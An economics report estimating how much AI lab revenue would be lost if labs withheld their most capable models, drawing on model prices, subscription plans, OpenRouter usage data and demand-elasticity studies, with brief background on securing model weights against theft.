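# How Much AI Revenue Depends on Selling the Most Capable Model

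## What a lab sells and what withholding its best model means

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Customers almost always use a model on servers that the lab runs or rents, rather than receiving a copy of it. They send text, code or images and get the model's answer back, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software call the model.

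API customers pay by the token, a piece of text that is usually part of a word. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, gives an average of about four tokens for every three words. A company that has a model read a 3,000-word contract and write a 300-word summary therefore pays for roughly 4,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, plus any tokens the model spends on reasoning first. Output costs more than input, so each has its own list price (the published price per million tokens, before discounts). People who use the app mostly pay a monthly subscription instead.

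Labs sell a range of models at different prices. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the price list in force from 27 May, has fifteen model entries for the company's own API. Buyers don't need the most capable model for every task. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 instead for most everyday coding and office work.

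A lab's flagship is the most capable model that more or less anyone can pay to use. Its strongest model is the most capable one it has, and the two are often different. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public but opens Mythos 5.2 only to users it has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same split in September for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The difference in capability may be small outside the fields that Anthropic considers dangerous. On the one science test for which Anthropic lists both models, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The difference is larger in biology and cybersecurity, because Anthropic's safeguards pass many of Fable's queries to a weaker model.

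A lab can also have a better model than the one it sells because it delays release. Acharya and Delaney recount in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while it held back, for months, another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

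Withholding a model means keeping it off general sale after it is finished, whether only the lab's staff use it or a few vetted customers do too. If a lab withholds its best model, the best one it can still sell to the general market is its second most capable.

### The proposal, and why security comes into it

Some people who worry about theft or misuse want labs to deliberately withhold their best models. In the version considered here, the lab keeps the weights of its strongest model inside one tightly secured facility and earns its revenue from smaller models, some of which it trains on the strongest model's outputs.

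A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, make up a file of several terabytes. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. A lab that sells a model to millions of people has to run many copies on many servers, all reachable from the internet at any hour. RAND lists this need for constant availability among the hard limits on how far a lab can isolate a commercial model, and warns that a single less secure copy can undo good security everywhere else. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of the next few years by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), spies steal a three-terabyte model in under two hours by taking about 4% of it from each of some 25 servers. Specialised hardware can shield weights while a server uses them. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced deployments of this kind rely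 on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a blueprint for the sealed facility. It describes a network with no outside connections and no publicly accessible parts. Each "weight enclave" in the network sits in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that several terabytes of weights could not get out in any useful time. Lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests similarly confining a model to a handful of sites so that another party could check how its developer uses it.

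A lab might serve a few government customers from inside such a building, but it could not run ChatGPT from one. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level of security, least of all for a model in commercial use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion, that proven technology is enough to build facilities that run models and withstand attacks by the most capable states. But limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make these facilities a poor fit for general use, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

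So the revenue has to come from the smaller models. Labs usually make good small models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading lab keeps its two strongest models in-house for months. When rivals release something competitive, it releases a distilled version that is weaker than the original but ten times cheaper and still better than anything else on the market. Real labs may not have that kind of lead. Distillation is also a security risk, and Thiergart and colleagues list a protected model's outputs among the things that need guarding because an adversary could distill from them. A lab that sells a distilled model gives outsiders some of the strongest model's ability, and has to decide how much to give.

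One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* asked how labs would keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Another replied that further training and distillation could keep making the public models better and cheaper, even if outsiders never got the largest one. Nevo raises a related worry in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that a lab investing heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if the other market leaders don't do the same.

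### Three quantities of revenue

People who argue about the cost of withholding often mean different things by it, and it helps to give the candidates names.

*Flagship revenue* is what customers pay to use the flagship. *Halo revenue* is what they pay for the lab's other products because they see the lab as the leader. *Switching losses* are what the lab loses when customers move their work to a rival's better product.

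A hypothetical software firm that makes booking systems for clinics pays one lab $100,000 a month. It spends $40,000 on the flagship model, which does the hard programming, $35,000 on a cheap model that answers routine email, and $25,000 on staff subscriptions. The lab then finishes a stronger model. If the lab sold it, the firm would give it some jobs that the current flagship gets wrong, and the firm's programming bill would rise from $40,000 to $55,000.

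If the lab withholds the model instead, the firm keeps using the next model down and still pays $40,000 for it. The lab loses only the $15,000 the firm would have spent on extra work, not the full $55,000 of flagship revenue. Counting all flagship revenue as lost is probably the easiest mistake here.

The halo is harder to see. Say that $20,000 of the firm's spending on email and subscriptions goes to this lab only because the engineers think the lab is the best and a single supplier is less trouble. Withholding the best model doesn't change that spending at first. The engineers may even think more of a lab that publishes striking results from a model they can't buy. If they later decide that the lab has fallen behind, the firm may take the $20,000 elsewhere when the contract comes up for renewal.

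Then a rival releases a model that programs better than the next model down. Within weeks, the firm moves $30,000 of its programming work to the rival, which is a switching loss. The $20,000 follows some months later. The lab now gets $50,000 of the $115,000 a month it could have had, and $50,000 of the $65,000 shortfall came after the rival's release.

The numbers are made up, but real halo revenue and switching losses overlap in the same way. The $20,000 is halo revenue while the lab earns it and a switching loss once it is gone, so any estimate has to count it only once. The halo also helps a lab raise money. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) points out that even a model that loses money demonstrates progress, which attracts customers and helps the lab fund the next model. A lab that withholds its best model might still raise funds this way by showing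 it to investors in private, as *Model access for third-parties* suggests.

### Why the gap to rivals matters more than capability

In the example, only the rival's product changed, while the quality of the lab's withheld model and its next model down stayed the same. Customers choosing a supplier compare the models on sale, so switching losses depend on how much better or worse the lab's next model down is than the best rival model on sale. The strongest model doesn't affect that comparison while it is withheld.

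If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 off sale along with Mythos 5.2, its next model down would have been Opus 5.5, according to the company's own published test scores.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
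| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

On the first coding test Anthropic would still have had the best score without Fable 5.2. On the second, and in scientific research, it would have dropped behind OpenAI. In business workflows it trails Google either way, though the shortfall would have grown from 2.5 points to 11.4. So the same decision could cost a lot of revenue from one kind of customer and very little from another. (Anthropic chose which tests and rivals to list, and customers also care about price, speed and habit, so the table can't predict sales.)

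Absolute capability still matters for jobs that are worth paying for only once a model can do them reliably. The clinic software firm's extra $15,000 was for work of that kind. If no lab sells a model that can do the job, a lab that withholds one loses that revenue, but not to a competitor.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. That is 8 points on the group's capability index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If the average holds, a lab whose next model down is six months behind the frontier would be charging for something that customers could match with a free download and rented computers. Closed rivals can catch up even faster. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken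 the base model of GPT-5 within three months, and they liken frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates rapidly. A lab with a comfortable lead could therefore lose little revenue by withholding a model for a month but a great deal by withholding it for a year.

All of this assumes that rivals keep releasing their strongest models. If they withheld them too, the gap between the models on sale might hardly change.

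### What evidence could measure each quantity

Flagship revenue should be the easiest of the three to measure, but labs don't publish revenue by model. To estimate what GPT-5 had earned, Sevilla and colleagues had to use OpenAI's entire revenue from August to December 2025, about $6 billion, and treat everything it sold then as one "GPT-5 bundle". Outsiders can get a closer estimate from records of tokens or spending for each model, ideally from a period when a cheaper model of similar quality came out and customers had a reason to trade down. Records from such a period would show how much flagship revenue remains when customers switch to the next model down.

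The best evidence of switching losses is customer numbers or spending before and after a rival's release, or before and after a period when a lab's best model was unavailable. Price cuts, advertising and shortages of computing power tend to occur in the same weeks, so their effects are hard to separate, and revenue that was already growing fast can hide a loss. What customers say about how easily they could leave, and what a lab tells its investors about this, can provide further evidence.

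The halo is the hardest to measure, because invoices don't show why a customer chose a supplier. The strongest evidence would be a fall in sales of a lab's cheaper products after it lost the lead in capability, even though the quality and price of those products hadn't changed.

Seven cases from 2024 to 2026 provide evidence of these kinds. Four are records of what labs charge for their top models, which models developers choose on the OpenRouter marketplace, what companies spent on Claude Fable 5 and the cheaper Opus 5, and what Anthropic's share prospectus discloses about its customers and their contracts. The other three concern pressure from rivals: the months in 2026 when Anthropic's strongest model was not on general sale, OpenAI's hurried response to Gemini 3, and the safety policies in which labs make their own restraint depend on what competitors do.

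## List prices and $200 subscriptions for top models, 2024 to 2026

If a lab withholds its flagship and a customer sends the same tokens to the next model down, the lab loses the difference between the two list prices. This gap is a crude first measure of the flagship revenue at risk, because a different model may need more or fewer tokens and big customers negotiate discounts. The table gives the gap for eight of the most expensive general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic have sold since early 2025, in dollars per million input/output tokens.

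| Model | On sale from | List price | Same lab's next model down | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | $75/$150 | GPT-4.1 (from April 2025), $2/$8 | 37.5 on input, 19 on output |
| o1-pro | 19 March 2025 (API) | $150/$600 | o1, $15/$60 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, vetted customers only | $25/$125 | Claude Opus 4.6, $5/$25 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 24 April 2026 | $30/$180 | GPT-5.5, $5/$30 | 6 |
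| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10/$50 | Claude Opus 4.8, $5/$25 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | $10/$50 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $4/$20; from 22 September GPT-6 Sol, $2/$10 | 2.5, then 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | $8/$40 | Claude Opus 5.5, $4/$20 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | $8/$40 | GPT-6.2 Sol, $2/$10 | 4 |

The top input price fell from $150 to $8 in twenty months, but the last column matters more for a lab that is considering withholding a model. A customer that sends 10 million input tokens a month and gets back 2 million output tokens would pay $160 at list price for either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. If that customer used the next model down instead, Anthropic would receive $80, losing half the bill, and OpenAI would receive $40, losing three-quarters.

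A lab can also widen the price gap between its flagship and its next model without changing the flagship's price. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came out nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra, at half the then-current price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost five times as much as GPT-6 Sol.

Competitors' prices limit what a lab can charge for its top model. On 9 November, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Anthropic had priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The prices match less closely for agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task, because agents re-read much of the same material at every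 step and labs charge less for this repeated ("cached") input. The cached rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is $0.40 per million tokens on OpenAI's API price list, *Flagship models*, and the rate for Fable 5.2 is half that.

### Paying for more compute or more speed

The largest multiples in the table belong to GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's Pro models. With the Pro models, customers pay mostly for extra compute rather than exclusive capability. OpenAI described o1-pro as a version of o1 that used more compute to answer hard problems, and charged ten times as much per token as it did for o1, which customers could already buy. It then sold o3-pro, GPT-5 pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same principle. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* warns developers that some requests take several minutes, and lists prices six times those in *GPT-5.5*.

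Since GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, developers have been able to switch on Pro as a mode. The name's meaning has changed further in ChatGPT, where OpenAI's rate card for large business customers lists "GPT-6 Pro" as GPT-6 Astra, at Astra's usual price of $10/$50.

OpenAI now charges a similar premium for speed. Ultrafast mode, which produces answers more quickly, costs $60/$300 for GPT-6 Astra, six times the standard rate. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times after that.

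A lab that withheld its strongest model could still charge extra for speed and for additional compute on its other models. OpenAI already sells Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Sol, and it listed o1-pro, which gave an existing model more compute, at ten times that model's price. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people paid it.

### What happened to GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing on record to a lab pulling its most expensive model for commercial reasons. OpenAI released it as a research preview in February 2025, calling it the company's largest and most capable chat model yet and especially good at creative work and understanding what users meant. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens (*OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*). It told developers that GPT-4.5 would leave the API on 14 July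 2025, though paying ChatGPT users kept access to it.

In TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5*, a company spokesperson says OpenAI is phasing out the model because GPT-4.1 is as good or better in key areas "at a much lower cost", and because OpenAI wants to prioritise building future models.

Some customers thought GPT-4.5 was still better at the things they cared about. On OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), one developer wrote that GPT-4.1 did far worse than GPT-4.5 in their own tests. Another was sorry to lose GPT-4.5 but already hesitated to use it because of the cost. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025) quotes Ben Hyak, co-founder of a firm that monitors AI products, who used GPT-4.5 and o3 more than any other models and called the decision to remove GPT-4.5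 "tragic".

Whether a lead justifies a price depends on what failure costs. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the financial data firm PitchBook, gives a formula for this. Each attempt at a typical agent task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, and each failed attempt wastes $17 of somebody's working time. If the model's charge per attempt is c and its chance of success is p, then

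cost per completed task = (c + $17 × (1 − p)) / p

At GPT-4.5's prices an attempt costs $6.30, and at GPT-4.1's about $0.22. Suppose GPT-4.1 succeeds three times out of four. A completed task then costs $5.95, including the time wasted on failures. A GPT-4.5 that never failed would still cost $6.30. If GPT-4.5 succeeded 85% of the time, a ten-point lead, it would be worth its price only where a failure cost more than about $45. Customers like that exist, but they are a small part of the market. (Agent work of this kind was less common in early 2025, and "success" is hard to define for a novelist who likes a model's prose, so the sums are only illustrative.)

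A twofold premium is much easier to justify. Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 an attempt and Fable 5 costs $1.20. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time, Fable has to succeed about 93% of the time to break even once the cost of failure is included. Without that cost, Fable would have to succeed twice as often as Opus, which is impossible.

So buyers will pay a premium like GPT-4.5's only if the model has a very large lead or mistakes are very expensive, and a lab that withholds a model with a narrow lead probably gives up little flagship revenue. GPT-4.5 is limited evidence for this, because outsiders can't tell whether few developers were buying it or OpenAI had a better use for the chips. OpenAI was also selling reasoning models such as o1, which were better at some problems, so GPT-4.5 was never clearly its strongest model.

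### When the dearer model is the cheaper one

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, compares costs on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its High effort setting. Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, needed its maximum effort setting to get nearly the same score and averaged $12.82 per task.

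A software company that insisted on that standard of work would therefore pay almost twice as much if Anthropic withheld Fable 5.2. Anthropic's revenue from that customer could rise, but Anthropic would also have to generate many more tokens, and the customer might give up on the harder jobs or try OpenAI. The comparison depends heavily on the settings. At maximum effort, Fable's average cost rose to $44.70, and it scored lower than it did one setting down.

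Whether Fable 5.2 is worth double the price of Opus 5.5 also depends on the job. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 41.3% for Fable and 21.3% for Opus on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects, so paying double looks sensible for that kind of work. It looks hard to defend for operating a computer, since Fable scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 and Opus scores 87.2%.

OpenAI's latest price cut was also bigger than its list price suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, but according to OpenAI it beats the older model by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports complaints from some early testers that the new models got stuck in loops or abandoned jobs early. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed changes from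 the last few days before launch.

### Do flagship prices fall over time?

The evidence that prices fall over time is clear for cheap models but less so for expensive ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) is the most systematic attempt so far to measure the difference. It combines prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many labs' models, with 3,237 records from Epoch AI. However, its trends over time are based on only 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, which Du compiled by hand.

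Du sorted these into tiers and fitted an exponential curve to each, P(t) = P₀e^(−λt), where P is the input price and t is time in years. The half-life, the time a price takes to halve, is ln 2 / λ. R² measures the share of the variation in prices that the curve accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 0.192 |
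| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 0.307 |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 0.031 |

The date explains only about 3% of the variation in flagship prices (R² = 0.031). The curve for economy models explains about a fifth of the variation, so their prices follow it less closely than the half-life suggests.

Du defines the tiers partly by price, which is a bigger problem. A model priced at $5 or less doesn't count as a flagship, so the flagship data miss some of the price falls they should capture. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, at exactly $5, would count as mid-tier. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, starting an example of falling mid-tier prices with GPT-4 at $30.

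The basic finding still fits what has happened since the study came out in March 2026. In July, Rolfes gave the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's top model, as $5/$30, and proposed that the market would be in a price war if OpenAI or Anthropic cut flagship prices by 15% or more before the end of August. On 21 August, OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by 33%, and called the new rates promotional. Two weeks later it released a new top model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10/$50, double Sol's July price for input.

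A given level of capability loses value quickly, while labs keep adding new models at the top of the range. In April 2026, Anthropic sold Mythos Preview at $25/$125 and restricted it to vetted customers because of the model's hacking abilities. In June it offered the same customers Mythos 5, which it described as comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at $10/$50, a 60% cut in about two months. A lab that holds a model back for half a year can't expect to charge the original price when it does sell it, so it never recovers most of the premium it gave up.

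### What the $200 plans sell

The expensive monthly plans began with OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) described a $200 plan with unlimited use of o1 and access to o1 pro mode, so subscribers were paying both for more use and for a feature the $20 plan didn't have. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was losing money on the plan because people used it much more than expected. The fee is the same however much a subscriber uses the model, so heavy use can cause a loss.

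OpenAI's rivals followed within months. Anthropic launched its Max plans in April 2025 at $100 and $200, with five and twenty times the usage of its $20 plan. Google launched AI Ultra in May at $249.99, and xAI launched SuperGrok Heavy in July at $300. Those two plans did sell exclusive access, to Google's Deep Think mode and to Grok 4 Heavy. But Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, like o1-pro, got better answers by using more compute on each question, in their case by pursuing several lines of reasoning at once.

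Anthropic went furthest in charging subscribers for more usage rather than for a better model. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it included the model in both its $20 and Max plans until 22 June, with more usage on Max. After that, it planned to charge all subscribers extra for Fable until it had enough capacity to include the model in the plans again.

OpenAI has also moved away from exclusive access. Its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500, all of which include the Pro models. The plans differ in their usage limits, and the $500 plan adds Ultrafast. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan as well. According to Yotta Labs (2026), an AI vendor, Plus subscribers can use it only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office tasks and programming, while Pro subscribers also get it in ordinary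 chat, which is about the only exclusive access left at OpenAI.

The flagship does matter to these subscribers. On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 plans because of what it called unprecedented demand for the model. *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed sales on 30 September with about half the previous allowance, measured at API prices, and argued that cheaper models and the end of a five-hour cap would make up for the cut. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that existing subscribers would lose half their usage from 30 October, and also covers the launch of the $500 plan.

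Many of the people who rushed to buy in September could have had limited access to Astra for $20, but they wanted to use it heavily. If OpenAI had withheld Astra, existing subscribers would still have had a reason to pay for large amounts of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rush would probably not have happened.

Figures for how many people pay for these plans are scarce. A million subscribers at $200 a month would bring in $2.4 billion a year. Rolfes put OpenAI's total run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at roughly $30 billion in July 2026, so each million subscribers would equal about 8% of it.

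### Demand, serving cost and scarce chips

A high list price may reflect the cost of running the model, or a shortage of chips to run it on, just as easily as what customers think the model is worth.

Output costs more than input because, as Rolfes explains, a model processes a prompt in one parallel pass but generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the entire model from memory for each of those tokens. Labs spread the cost by serving many customers in the same pass. All else equal, a larger model still costs more per token because the chips have more to read.

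Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 to serve per million output tokens. At a cost of $7, Opus 4.8 earns a gross margin of 72% on its $25 price, and Mythos 5, which has the same price as Fable 5, earns 86% on a price twice as high. These margins are based on the same $7 cost, but outsiders don't know whether the bigger model costs more to serve. If it costs $14, its margin is also 72%, and its doubled price reflects only its doubled cost.

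Du argues that market power explains the premium for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the data, these models cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. Then the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. If reasoning were inherently expensive, Du says, no firm could profitably sell it at $0.55. R1's price shows that a rival can eliminate a premium. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's costs, since o1 may have been much more expensive to run and DeepSeek may not have been making a profit. The 31.5 figure is also an average of only four quarters, in which the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 83.

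The chip shortage bears more directly on withholding, because a lab whose servers are full can run its flagship only by running less of the next model down. Suppose a server can produce 10 million Opus 5.5 output tokens in some period, worth $200 at list price. If Fable 5.2 needs twice the computing per token, the same server produces 5 million Fable tokens, also worth $200, so Anthropic could withhold Fable, fill the servers with Opus work and lose no revenue. If Fable needs only 20% more computing, the server produces about 8.3 million Fable tokens worth $333, and withholding Fable would lose 40% of that revenue. If Fable needs three times as much computing, it brings in $133, and Anthropic would earn more by not selling it.

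A lab that stops selling its flagship can make up the lost revenue with the next model down only while customers are waiting for that model. If it has idle servers, it loses whatever the flagship earned above its running costs. OpenAI's halt to $200 subscriptions in September and Anthropic's cautious rollout of Fable 5 in June suggest that both were short of capacity at the time. By November both were cutting flagship prices, which a lab has much less reason to do when many customers are waiting.

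## OpenRouter: how usage responds to price and quality

OpenRouter, the marketplace that supplied many of Du's prices, has the best public record of what developers do when they can easily switch to a cheaper model. Customers can send requests to hundreds of models from competing labs through one API, and trying a rival's model takes little more than changing the model name in the request. OpenRouter passes on the price each model's host charges and makes most of its money from a 5.5% fee on the credits customers buy.

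A lab's direct customers may find it hard to switch models because they have signed contracts or written software for that lab's API alone. OpenRouter removes most of those obstacles, though developers still have to check that prompts written for one model work on another. Someone who keeps paying for an expensive model there probably wants that model. Frank Nagle, a researcher at MIT, told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts users who are more willing to use open models, because the site is meant for switching between models. So if buyers pay a premium on OpenRouter, buyers who can't switch as easily will probably pay it too. But a premium could also disappear on OpenRouter and survive among those other buyers.

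### A nearly flat line through 100 trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of billions of requests that used more than 100 trillion tokens. The team, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, could see which model handled each request and how many tokens it used, but not the text. For the price analysis, they calculated what customers paid per million tokens over the thirteen months to November 2025, combining input and output and including discounts for cached input.

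They then plotted every model by price and total use, on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line through the points. The line was almost flat. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Five of their examples show why. The last two columns set Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 100. Spending is price times use.

| Model | Paid per million tokens | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 100 | 100 |
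| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | $0.39 | 48 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 65 | 5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

Developers used Claude more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Claude cost thirteen times as much. Qwen 2 7B, a small and weak model, attracted little use despite its very low price. GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive of the five, brought in less than 1% as much revenue as Claude, but it was new at the time.

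OpenRouter customers spent their money mostly on good models at middling prices. Claude Sonnet 4, which was used nearly as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost almost the same, was in the tier below Opus in Anthropic's range. A lab that withheld only its most expensive model in 2025 would have lost little revenue from these customers.

### Why the line is not an elasticity

Aubakirova and colleagues may be right that demand is relatively insensitive to price and that closed labs have pricing power for important work, but the flat line they cite as evidence can't support that conclusion.

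Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price. Measuring it requires changing a model's price while holding everything else constant. A line fitted to price and usage across different models doesn't isolate the effect of price, because more expensive models are usually better.

Suppose three labs each sell one model, and developers halve their use of any model whose price doubles, which is an elasticity of −1. The models differ in quality, so they would attract different amounts of work even if they all cost $1.

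| Model | Use it would get at $1 | Actual price | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | $1 | 100 |
| Better | 192 | $2 | 96 |
| Best | 368 | $4 | 92 |

Someone who sees only the last two columns will find that a 10% lower price goes with about 0.6% more use, just as on OpenRouter. They would predict that halving the best model's price would raise its use from 92 to 96, but its use would actually double to 184.

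In general, if e is the size of the true elasticity, g is the percentage gain in use from 1% more quality, and h is the percentage by which quality rises when price rises by 1%, then

slope of the line = −e + g × h

In the example, e is 1 and g × h is 0.94, so the slope is −0.06. The slope would be the same if price hardly mattered and more expensive models were no better, so we can't tell from the chart which explanation is right.

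Caching distorts the slope in the other direction. Heavy users get more of their input at the cached rate, so heavier use lowers the average price they pay. That would make demand look more sensitive to price than it is, though probably not by enough to cancel the effect of quality.

### Holding the model fixed

One way to remove quality from the comparison is to look at a single model that several companies sell. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and hosts charge different prices for identical weights. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used these differences to estimate elasticity from 32,539 daily observations of hosts and models on OpenRouter. Their regression has the form

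log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum input length + fixed effects

where β is the elasticity and the fixed effects absorb whatever the researchers want to hold constant. With a fixed effect only for the date, so that the regression still compares different models, they got −0.55. Adding one for each model, which removes differences in quality, doubled the figure to −1.08. In the version they prefer, they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for daily swings in each model's popularity, and got −1.11.

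The jump from −0.55 to −1.08 reflects the same bias as in the three-model example. At an elasticity of −1.11, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12% and revenue by 1%. If the flat line showed the true elasticity, the same cut would raise use by only 0.6% and reduce revenue by 9%. But the standard error on −1.11 is 0.22, which gives a 95% range of roughly −0.7 to −1.5, so a price cut could either raise or lower revenue.

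The −1.11 elasticity measures how work moves between companies that serve the same open-weight model, which ought to be easier than moving between models, so it isn't the elasticity of demand for Claude or GPT. Part of the response is also automatic, because some customers let OpenRouter's software choose the host, which tends to pick cheap ones. Demirer and colleagues expect total market demand to respond substantially less than this in the short run. Over a year or more it could respond much more, because firms need time to find new uses for cheaper models.

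Nobody can run the same regression on closed models, because their prices rarely change. In a typical week of the study, prices changed for only 0.9% of closed-model tokens, against 10.5% of open-model tokens. OpenAI's August 2026 price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol could provide the variation needed, but GPT-6 Astra came out two weeks later, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the price cut from that of the new model.

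### What launches reveal about withholding

A lab that withholds a model removes a product instead of changing its price. Economists would want to know the diversion ratio, the share of the product's customers who would switch to each alternative. If most would buy the same lab's next model down, withholding the model costs the lab little.

Model launches offer a rough view of this in reverse. Fradkin (2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 in *Demand for LLMs* and looked for abrupt changes around three releases. Demirer and colleagues later extended the work to six releases on OpenRouter and two on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

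When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama continued as before. Claude Sonnet 4 later replaced much of the use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though a substantial group of customers stayed with the older model.

Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so in the first weeks after 3.7 launched in February, customers mostly moved work from one Anthropic product to another at the same price. If Anthropic had withheld 3.7 for a month, it would probably have kept nearly all the revenue from that work.

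Three other models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, gained heavy use after launch with no obvious break in the use of rival models. Grok was helped by being free to users of the coding app Roo Code. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for input and scored 72.9% on a coding test where Claude, without its reasoning mode, scored 60.4%, but Claude remained more heavily used in the weeks Fradkin studied.

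This result is less reassuring than it sounds for a lab whose rivals have just overtaken it, because the method would miss a slow loss of usage. It assumes that nothing else important happened around the launch and that the new model didn't bring new customers to OpenRouter. Daily traffic on the site grew from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion in the three months of Fradkin's data. In a market growing that fast, Claude's usage may not fall even if a rival takes a lot of work that would otherwise have gone to Claude.

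Market shares over the whole year suggest this happened. Anthropic's share peaked at about half of all tokens in early 2025, but by the middle of the year Google led with just over 40%. Anthropic's switching loss probably came more from new work going to Google than from existing work leaving, so a lab looking for departing customers would have been slow to notice it.

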